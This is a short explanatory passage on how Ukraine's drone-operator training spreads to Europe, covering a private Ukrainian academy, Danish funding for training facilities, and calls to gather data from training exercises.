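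Global Drone Academy, a private Ukrainian school, had trained more than 6,300 operators by about late 2025 and has opened a branch in Latvia, according to dev.ua. In February 2026, Denmark announced €33 million for training facilities in Ukraine. The funding supports the Ukrainian system and may help Denmark learn from it, but does not change how Danish operators qualify.

Adoption appears to have gone further in courses and partnerships than in certification rules. In June 2026, Matlack and Gill were still urging European governments to involve manufacturers in training and to collect data from exercises. Such data would have an advantage over combat recordings because instructors on a training range can go and see which vehicle the drone hit.
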